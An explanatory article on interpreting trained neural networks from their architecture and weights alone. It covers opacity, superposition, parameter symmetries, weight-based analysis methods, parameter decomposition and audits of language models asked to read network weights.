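# Explaining a trained model when its training history is unknown

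## What is visible in a finished model and what is missing

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers called weights determine what each step does, and training sets their values. During training, a program runs the network on example data, scores the outputs against some target (the objective), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this until the developers stop it. The weights then stay fixed. Research into how the resulting network produces its outputs is usually called interpretability.

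A post-optimisation explanation describes how a trained network works using only what exists after training. The investigator has the architecture, meaning the plan of the network's parts and connections, and the weights. These are enough to run the network on any input, record every intermediate value, or change one of those values and see the effect on the output. The investigator lacks the training history, which consists of the training data, the objective, the settings of the optimiser (the program that adjusted the weights) and the checkpoints (copies of the weights from earlier in training). Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model has less access than this.

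### Weights without a history

Most models that the public can download come in roughly this condition. Moonshot AI announced its language model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights and a configuration file ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses the configuration file to report that the model has 93 layers, of which 69 use one kind of attention mechanism and 24 use another. Such a layout does not show which texts the developers used to train the model.

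In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls a model "open source" only if it comes with its training data and code, and "open weights" if people can download and run it. He classes Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM as open weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes the data and methods behind these four families as opaque to varying degrees, and *Instella* (2025) adds that most open-weights releases also withhold optimiser settings.

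Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a mass of text. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 criteria on average. None of them gave the make-up of its data by subject area, enough information to replicate the data, or the training code. Later releases were not reliably better documented. The first three DeepSeek releases in the sample each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise reports that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe.

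Investigators usually know something about a model's training, though, because they have a technical report with some useful information. In Islam and Zaman's sample, 37 of the 41 releases met the criterion on training objectives, and 23 of the 27 open-weight releases stated how much data they used. Some releases disclose much more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, presents six language models together with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints from every stage.

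### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. h1 and h2 are units, also called neurons, and together they form a layer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (all equal to 1 here), adds a constant called the bias (0 for h1, −1 for h2) and applies relu. A unit's value on a particular input is its activation. Nine numbers define the network: four weights into the units, two biases, two weights out of the units, and an output bias of 0. People usually call all nine weights, including the biases.

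| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can ask what this example network computes, how its parts compute it, and why training produced those parts. On these four inputs, it computes "exactly one input is on". The first unit counts the inputs that are on. The second stays at 0 until both are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count of 2. We cannot tell from the nine numbers why training produced these parts, because the numbers could have come from a training run on these four cases, from a run on something else, or from a person who chose them by hand.

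The missing history also affects the first question. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily, passing below 0 once the sum exceeds 2. With both inputs at 0.5, the output is therefore 1, although neither input is fully on. "Exactly one input is on" is a good description only for someone who knows that the inputs are always 0 or 1, which is a fact about the data.

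### Two kinds of opacity

Philosophers similarly separate the question about training from the other two. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data. He compares this with two ways a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to the patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer, which requires knowledge of those patients.

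Size alone can make a model inference-opaque without making it training-opaque. Søgaard tests this by taking a simple model that people can follow, adding one property typical of neural networks, and checking whether people can still follow it. One of his simple models is naive Bayes, a classifier whose parameters are plain statistics of the training data, such as how often a given word occurs in positive film reviews. With a million parameters, it becomes inference-opaque because nobody can keep that many small considerations in mind at once. It does not become training-opaque, since anyone who has the data can still work out any single parameter.

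Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Their second term is broader than Søgaard's because it covers any failure to understand how the weights evolve during training. A network's designers often don't understand this process even though they have every record of it. Stein and Raidl argue that this is because the result of training is sensitive to the random starting weights and the training data, and because the updates feed back on one another. If they are right, having the missing records would not by itself explain why training produced these parts. They do expect progress on learning opacity to help with prediction opacity, because learning directly produces the weights.

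An older distinction does not match this one, and its wording can mislead. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasted transparency, which concerns how a model works, with post-hoc interpretation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. Written justifications of decisions and heat maps over images are both post hoc in this sense. Lipton divided transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably arrives at a single solution. Post-optimisation explanation is done after training, which makes it sound post hoc, but much of this work seeks decomposability, a form of transparency.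 It has to do without algorithmic transparency. Lipton warned that his division was not absolute.

Unlike the example network, Kimi K3 is not simulatable. Anyone who downloads it still has, in one sense, a complete description of it, because the architecture and weights determine what it computes on every input. Reading the weights aloud at one per second would take about 89,000 years. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that information can be open to scrutiny and still need further work before people can understand it. Size is only part of the difficulty. The list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 describes the example network completely, but few readers would see "exactly one input is on" in it without doing the sums. Different lists can also define the same function, since swapping the positions of units in a layer,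 along with their connections, doesn't change the output. Søgaard points out that ten items can be ordered in more than 3.5 million ways to show how hard it can be to tell whether two networks compute the same thing.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The layers then add to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation as a running sum:

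list after layer L = initial list + everything that the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to L have added

The running list is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can use, scores how well each key matches the query, and converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. It then mixes other vectors from those positions, called values, in these proportions and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It has the same form as the example network (weighted sums, biases, a function such as relu, then weighted sums again), but with thousands of units instead of two. Some models, including K3, replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only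 a few of them on each token.

A weighted combination of the units in a layer, called a direction, can also carry information. In the example network, h1 − 2·h2 is high only when exactly one input is on, which is not true of h1 or h2 alone. If we plot the two activations as a point on a plane, the output measures how far the point lies along the arrow (1, −2). A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction rather than to one unit.

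Individual units are natural things to examine inside an MLP, because relu or a similar function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such function. Rotating its coordinates and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would leave the computation unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate there to have a meaning.

### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

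Even inside MLPs and similar layers, a single unit often has more than one meaning. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The standard example, which the AI developer Anthropic (2023) repeats, is a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, a network with two units can represent three features using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Projecting these onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and relu sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the correct feature strengths. When the first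 two features are both present at strength 1, each is measured as 0.5 instead. The scheme therefore works well if features rarely occur together. It also makes the units hard to interpret, because all three features change the first unit's activation.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic units do not prove it, and they cite work from 2024 in which such units arose even though there were enough units for every feature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who had helped to establish the superposition explanation, argues that it was wrong for Inception v1. When he retrained the model after changing its architecture but not its size or data, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates from preliminary audits that about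 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sign of a unit's activation) have one main function. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and he concedes that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single thing.

The experimental evidence supports a more limited claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the expert units of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the units' activations to zero on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most units had one clearly dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP units are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are second networks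 that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the residual stream. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the software is John the Ripper), though the two questions make the unit look polysemantic. In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Some of what researchers recorded as polysemanticity may therefore come from sorting units by their inputs alone.

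Even if every unit had a clear meaning, an investigator would still have a great many to account for. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open models need on each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. An explanation of how the largest model processes a single token would therefore have that many parts, even if it covered only the units the model needs.

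## Reading the weights without running the model

An investigator can learn something about a downloaded model without running it, by rearranging, rescaling and multiplying its weight matrices. Some of the numbers in those matrices are arbitrary, because other numbers would have produced exactly the same outputs. Finding these first makes sense, since an explanation should not depend on them.

### Removing what is arbitrary

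*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change to the weights that doesn't change the network's output on any input. The simplest case is reordering units. In the example network, reordering the units turns the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, −2, 1, 0.

Rescaling works because relu(c·z) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. Take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the permitted change as

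(w, b, a) → (c·w, c·b, a/c)

Applying this to h2 with c = 2 gives

h2 = relu(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2)

output = h1 − 1·h2

When both inputs are on, h2 is now 2 instead of 1, but its outgoing weight is −1 instead of −2, so it still cancels the 2 from h1.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight into h2 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation of h2 when both inputs are on | 1 | 2 |
| Weight out of h2 | −2 | −1 |
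| Incoming weight × outgoing weight, through h2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of inputs above which h2 is active | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows show why comparing the sizes of two relu units' weights or activations means little. The last two rows are facts about the function. If we plot the output against the sum of the inputs, the slope rises by 1 where the sum is 0 and falls by 2 where the sum is 1. Any two-unit relu network that computes this function on all inputs must have one unit for each of these bends, with the same two products, so such networks can differ only in the order and scaling of their units.

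A layer of n ReLU units can be reordered in n! ways and rescaled by n free factors without changing the network's output, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Reordering also preserves the output with any other activation function, but rescaling does not for curved functions such as tanh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, adds that a network has the symmetries of all its parts.

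Deeper relu networks can have further ways to change the weights without changing the function, which *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) investigates. Suppose we add a second layer to the example network, with a unit relu(−h1 − 1). Since h1 is never negative, this unit is never active, and its outgoing weights could be anything. For networks that meet a certain geometric condition, though, earlier work had shown that one can recover the weights from the function, up to reordering and rescaling. To compare two relu networks, an investigator can first put both into a standard form, for instance by scaling every unit until its incoming weights have length 1. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) takes this general approach, normalising the parameters before comparing them.

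### Reading the two ends

Weights are easiest to interpret where they connect directly to something whose meaning we know. In the first layer of an image classifier, each weight multiplies the value of one pixel, so an investigator can display a unit's incoming weights as a small picture. For a unit that detects edges, the picture shows a bright stripe next to a dark one. Barez and colleagues recount that a 2014 study of the image classifier AlexNet found edge detection in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones. Weights in the deeper layers multiply the activations of other units, so an investigator can't display them the same way.

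The weights at both ends of a language model can be read directly. The embedding matrix, W_E, holds the list of numbers with which each token enters the residual stream. The unembedding matrix, W_U, holds one direction per token. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, based on how far the final list of numbers points along that token's direction. A higher logit means a higher probability. If we deleted every layer in between, the model would compute W_U·W_E, a table with a score for every pair of current and next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that such a model could at best learn how often one token follows another, for example "Obama" after "Barack". In a full model, this table is still one term in the sum that produces the logits, but it no longer matches those frequencies exactly because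 the layers also help predict which token follows.

### What an attention head looks for and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices. W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys, W_V produces the values, and W_O writes the result back to the residual stream. It is not very useful to read them one at a time, because an investigator could transform all the queries and apply the opposite transformation to the keys without changing a single score. The products do not have this problem. If a is the list at the current position and b the list at an earlier one, then

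attention score = aᵀ·(W_Qᵀ·W_K)·b

what the head adds if it attends only to b = (W_O·W_V)·b

The query-key product determines where the head looks, and the value-output product determines what it does with what it finds there. Elhage and colleagues put tokens at both ends of each product, which gives two tables:

W_Eᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·W_E (how strongly each token attends to each other token)

W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E (how attending to each token changes the logit of each other token)

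With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so an investigator has to search them with a program or a language model's help. In transformers with one layer and no MLPs, the largest entries often made sense, and they also explained some odd mistakes. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the first table links "keep" only with "in" and "at", the second links it only with "mind" and "bay", and neither contains the three-way combination. Even in such a small model, the tables do not determine how much attention a token receives, because attention is divided among all the tokens in the text.

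*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) used both products to explain one head, L10H7, in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Earlier researchers had noticed that this head made the correct answer less likely in certain narrow tasks. The paper proposed that the head prevents mistaken repetition. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

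They first checked the value-output product by calculating, for each token in the vocabulary, how the head would change all the logits if it attended to that token alone. They represented each token by the output of the model's first MLP, which acts as the token's effective embedding, so this step requires running a small part of the model on single tokens, but not on text. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token should be among those whose logits fall most when the head attends to it. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed, and for 98.86 per cent it was among the most suppressed 5 per cent.

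The query-key product should make the head attend to a token that the model is about to predict. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding direction as the query, to represent the model being about to predict that token, and the effective embeddings of all the tokens as keys. In 95.72 per cent of cases, the best match for a token was the token itself. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that matched any token with itself might have produced this result. But the match was much weaker when they used effective embeddings for both queries and keys, which is evidence against that explanation.

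McDougall and colleagues then used OpenWebText, a replica of the model's training data, to test how much of the head's behaviour consists of attending to strongly predicted tokens and suppressing them. When they removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9 per cent of its original effect on the model's predictions. Restricting only where the head attended kept 95.2 per cent, and restricting only what it wrote kept 81.1 per cent, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. However, the restriction on attention relied on the model's actual predictions for each text. A version closer to the query-key calculation recovered less, and they acknowledge that the idealised calculation is not completely faithful to how the head works. Researchers also knew that L10H7 was worth studying from running the model, not from reading its weights.

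Multiplying the output matrix of one head by an input matrix of a head in a later layer similarly shows how much the later head reads of what the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of such a product virtual weights. *Talking Heads* (2024) broke heads into simpler parts and found that the weights alone could predict known interactions. Editing the weights on this basis often improved accuracy by more than 20 per cent on an artificial task of recalling an item from a list.

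More recent work questions whether a single head is the right unit to analyse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split up the attention layers of a small language model and found that the parts with a recognisable job, such as attending to the previous token, typically spanned several heads.

### Estimating quality from singular values

We can also use the weights to try to judge how good the whole model is, without working out what each part does. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. In the example network, the first-layer matrix is 2×2 and every entry is 1. It doubles the length of the arrow (1, 1) and shrinks (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0. The zero means that the difference between the two inputs has no effect on the network's output.

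A matrix in a large model has hundreds or thousands of singular values, and Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney noticed that training changes their distribution. If the entries are random, the squared singular values stay below a fairly sharp upper edge. After training, there is often a long tail of much larger ones. Writing u for a squared singular value, Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to this tail:

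density of u ∝ u^(−α), for u above a chosen cutoff

The fitted quantity is the exponent α. Doubling a value divides the density by 4 when α is 2 and by 16 when α is 4, so a lower α means a heavier tail. Their program WeightWatcher computes α and related measures for each layer, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) stresses that the program needs neither training data nor test data. One of the scores is α times the logarithm of the largest u, averaged over the layers.

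Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, report that such scores strongly predicted the accuracy of image classifiers in work from 2021, provided that one compared models within the same group. Mahoney is an author of both papers. Wilson and colleagues set out to explain why the scores work, and derived a new one that uses only the final layer:

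score = constant + ½·log(arithmetic mean of the u values / geometric mean of the u values)

If the u values are 1 and 4, the means are 2.5 and 2, and the second term is about 0.11. If both values are 2, the second term is 0. Better models should have lower scores. Across a large set of image classifiers, the rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.71. It was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six from the Qwen3.5 family.

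The language model results are weaker than they look. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, six models would still give a rank correlation at least as strong as Pythia's, positive or negative, about one time in six, and one at least as strong as Qwen3.5's about one time in ten. The six models in each family also differ in size, and larger models are usually more accurate, so an investigator might rank them just as well by counting parameters. Neither the new score nor the older ones worked for vision transformers or for classifiers trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) before the final layer.

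Wilson and colleagues also followed individual models through training and found correlations above 0.92 between the score and test error. But to calculate the score they needed a constant taken from the point in training where test error was lowest, so this result did depend on test data. In the image classifier they followed, test error was lowest when the tail was of intermediate heaviness, so a heavier tail is not always better.

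Another problem is that rescaling a relu network can change its spectral score without changing any of its outputs. When we doubled the weights into h2, the function stayed the same, but the larger singular value of the first-layer matrix rose from 2 to about 3.16. The scores can be informative only because training tends to leave weights at particular scales. They may help an investigator find undertrained layers, but they do not show what any layer computes.

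### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition tries to explain how a model works by splitting its full set of weights into pieces that each do one simple thing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. The method estimates how much each piece contributes to an output and keeps only those that contribute most.

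In that version, every piece was as large as the whole network, so memory ran out quickly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces called rank-one matrices, each of which measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another. The method also trains a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for each input, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative that looks for directions in the weights that account for the gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the weights) on each example.

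To try the basic idea on the example network, we can split its first-layer matrix into piece A, which holds the weights into h1, and piece B, which holds the weights into h2. When only one input is on, h2 is 0 with or without piece B, so the network needs only piece A. When both inputs are on, the correct output is 0. Removing A gives −2, removing B gives 2, and removing both gives 0 again because the two errors cancel. If we only tested removing both, we would wrongly conclude that the network needs neither.

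Bushnaq and colleagues designed their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to avoid this mistake. Besides random removals, it searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage among the pieces it considers unnecessary. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the change in the output under these worst-case removals
- the change in the output under random removals
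- the number of pieces needed per input
- a penalty on pieces that many inputs need
- the size of whatever part of the weights the pieces leave out

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, earlier versions had recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms spread over several units or working on features in superposition. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, one study had also found induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The new version decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which appears to be the largest anyone has decomposed as a whole. Kimi K3 is about 40,000 times as large. The method split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. Bushnaq and colleagues could describe what many of the pieces did,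 and by editing pieces by hand, they changed how the model predicts emotions.

With all the pieces in place, the prediction error was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the pieces that the method marked as necessary gave an error between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly one defines "necessary". The original model had reached that level after only 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so these pieces miss things it learned later. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging removals fairly well, but a search eight times as long found removals that destroyed the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such removals would not be desirable.

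*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares its pieces with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP using only a few active features at a time. The paper's method lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. It no longer had a clear advantage when both methods were trained on the same objective, although it was less prone to overfitting to that objective. The paper's online announcement nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models.

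All these versions pose a difficulty for an investigator without the training history. The pieces are made of weights, but finding them requires input data, because "necessary" means necessary on a particular input. Bushnaq and colleagues had trained their model themselves, so they knew what text to use.

### Layers that can be solved exactly

Relu is the main reason why one cannot simply multiply an MLP's matrices together. A bilinear layer avoids it. Each unit takes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

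unit = (w·x) × (v·x)

Suppose that w and v are both (1, −1). The unit then computes (x1 − x2)², which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 for the other two combinations. A single bilinear unit can thus replace both relu units of the example network on inputs of 0 and 1. (They differ elsewhere. At 0.5 and 0.5, the bilinear unit gives 0 and the relu network gives 1.)

Multiplying out gives x1² − 2·x1·x2 + x2², and we can store the coefficients in a symmetric table:

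| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |

Every symmetric table has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, that act independently. Here they are (1, −1), with strength 2, and (1, 1), with strength 0. We can therefore tell from the table, without trying any inputs, that the unit responds to the difference between the inputs and ignores their sum. For a layer with many units, an investigator chooses an output, such as the score for one class of image, and adds up the units' tables, weighted by their connections to that output. The eigenvectors of the resulting symmetric table show which input patterns raise the score and which lower it.

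Most existing models do not have such layers. The units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Tigges and colleagues studied, also multiply two weighted sums, but one sum first passes through a curved function similar to relu, so the table is inexact. Even in a purely bilinear network, the tables soon become unmanageable as layers are added, because the outputs of the first layer involve products of two inputs, those of the second products of four, and those of the third products of eight.

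### Why the middle layers are hard to read

With relu, the effect of a weight depends on which units are active. The example network's nine numbers give three formulas, one for each combination of active units that can occur. A layer with n relu units can have up to 2ⁿ such combinations, and in a middle layer, the weights alone do not show which of them ever occur.

Superposition adds a second difficulty. In the earlier example of three features sharing two units, the overlaps of −0.5 become virtual weights between different features if a later layer reads along the same three directions. These weights serve no purpose and arise because three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In their simplest toy model, the useful weights were clearly larger than the rest, but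 in a more realistic one the two groups overlapped in size, so an investigator could not use size to separate them.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same overlap in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. On the direct path from current token to next token, the largest virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight slightly harms the model's predictions, but someone reading the table would take it for the most important thing the model had learned about "IN". Elsewhere, the largest weights do make sense. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text point to pieces of Chinese characters.

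Another feature, in a middle layer, is active on line breaks in computer code. It depends on attention to code-like tokens earlier in the text, and strong negative weights keep it from responding to other kinds of white space. Its largest positive incoming weights come from token positions, which misleadingly suggests that it tracks location in the text. A second path through the attention layer almost exactly cancels the variation in these weights.

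Interference between layers arises in the residual stream, so it would remain an obstacle even if superposition did not tangle the units of an MLP. The "IN" example involves no MLP units. Cammarata disputes that superposition tangles these units, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees but still expects something like it in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap offer some encouragement. By moving units' outputs to other layers while the model ran, they found that what a unit writes to the stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

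Turner and colleagues could remove 70 per cent of the virtual weights without making the model's predictions much worse. That still left roughly 100 million, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. They chose which weights to remove by measuring each one's effect across about 537 million tokens of the model's training text.

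## Asking a language model to read the weights

An investigator with 100 million virtual weights to interpret might ask a language model to read them. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much smaller scale in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They put all 17,253 weights of a game-playing network into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked which game the network had learned. Astra had no tools, so it could not run the network or use a calculator. It answered Breakout, with 99 per cent confidence.

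The post appeared on 2 November 2026, and several groups tested its claims within the month. Its title also covers editing weights and writing them from scratch, which can be done without understanding a trained network.

### What Astra had to go on

Astra named the game that each of the four game-playing networks plays and the shape that each of three small image generators draws. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that the set-up helped a lot. The games take place on a 10 × 10 grid with five input channels, and the prompt labelled each channel by its role: agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame. The first layer has 32 units, so 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect directly to a known cell and a known kind of object. In the image generators, the last layer's weights connect to pixels and already look roughly like the shape.

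These are the two ends of a network, where weights are easiest to interpret. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) used three lines of Python to measure the size of the weights leaving each input cell and plotted the results as heat maps. The Breakout map has a bright row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The weights leaving a cell that is never active during training get no updates and stay small, so each map roughly shows where objects appeared.

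The experiments on language models differed in method from those on games, because Astra could write Python programs for the language-model experiments. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, criticises Takehi and colleagues for presenting the two together despite this difference. Astra correctly named the language of three small text models whose input and output layers had been removed, choosing from three candidates, in all six attempts, but its stated confidence was only 48 to 62 per cent.

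Astra did worse when asked which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user. According to Maier, all four attempts using only the weights failed. Astra then picked the right model in three out of three pairs after inspecting attention patterns on texts it chose. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Inspecting attention patterns also requires running the models, so Astra was no longer relying on the weights alone.

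### Moving the labels and scrambling the weights

Astra's correct answers could have come from the numbers, from its knowledge of famous games, or from both. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) used image classifiers to try to separate these sources. The audit covers five datasets: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle), KMNIST (Japanese characters), photographs of cats and dogs, photographs of fast food, and SAT-6 (satellite images of six kinds of land cover).

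Ahmed trained networks of about 125,000 weights on these datasets and gave the weights to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as text, rounded to three decimal places. The prompt included a description of the layers and the input format, a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, but not the names of the dataset or the classes. Opus had no tools.

Opus recognised CIFAR-10 in the first two networks, with 90 and 92 per cent confidence. It based this on a real pattern in the last layer's weights, which separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In the dataset's standard order, those four are the vehicles. But anyone who remembers that order can infer the class names from this grouping without working out what any filter detects.

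Ahmed therefore renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This label permutation leaves the accuracy unchanged, and someone who had traced what each output responds to could still tell a truck from a horse. Opus found the group at its new position but then concluded that the outputs were in the standard order, and it misnamed all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It took the automobile and the truck for a deer and a horse.

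In the shuffled-weight control, Ahmed scrambled the values within each of the network's 22 arrays. This preserved the layer sizes and the values themselves, but left the network unable to classify anything. Opus correctly reported that the vehicle grouping was missing, but it did not detect the scrambling. It still guessed CIFAR-10, a guess it said "relies partly on it being the most common dataset". Its confidence fell to 45 per cent, which is a pass under Ahmed's scoring rules because it is below 50.

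| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Opus 5.5's answer | Stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.36 | CIFAR-10 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, outputs renumbered | 82.37 | CIFAR-10 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled | 7.78 | CIFAR-10 | 45 |
| KMNIST | 97.84 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80 |
| Cats and dogs | 87.70 | CIFAKE (real and AI-generated images) | 30 |
| Fast food | 54.67 | CIFAR-10 | 45 |
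| SAT-6 | 99.57 | CIFAR-10 animals | 70 |

The SAT-6 network had slightly different layer sizes from the others in the table, and Ahmed used a revised question for it that did not ask for a well-known dataset. Opus correctly found a feature that raises output 4, and described it as "dark green". The feature responds to green but not to darkness. Opus also mislabeled output 4 as "frog", when it stands for trees.

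Opus was accurate on details it could calculate. In Ahmed's tallies, 2 of 164 quoted values or small groups of values were wrong. Opus also worked out that two networks had stopped training after about three updates. Their normalisation layers store a running variance that starts at 1 and keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each update, and the stored values were close to 0.9³ = 0.729.

Opus's claims about the middle of the network were less reliable. In one session on cats and dogs, it sampled 10 of 78 hidden units and found that the evidence for a class was strongest at the top of the image, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. Over all 78 units, however, the evidence is strongest in the second of four rows. Opus reported in the sessions that it had sampled the middle layers only sparsely.

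The weights did influence the answers, since Opus inferred CIFAR-10 from one network and greyscale strokes from another of the same shape, with the same prompt. The audit has serious limits, though. It tested only one model, which was not the one Takehi and colleagues used, and it ran most configurations once, including both controls. Nobody asked Opus to calculate the output for a specific input, the most direct test of whether it can trace a network. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may not be feasible for any reader. Ahmed also had Anthropic's Claude Code assign the scores, with no independent second rater.

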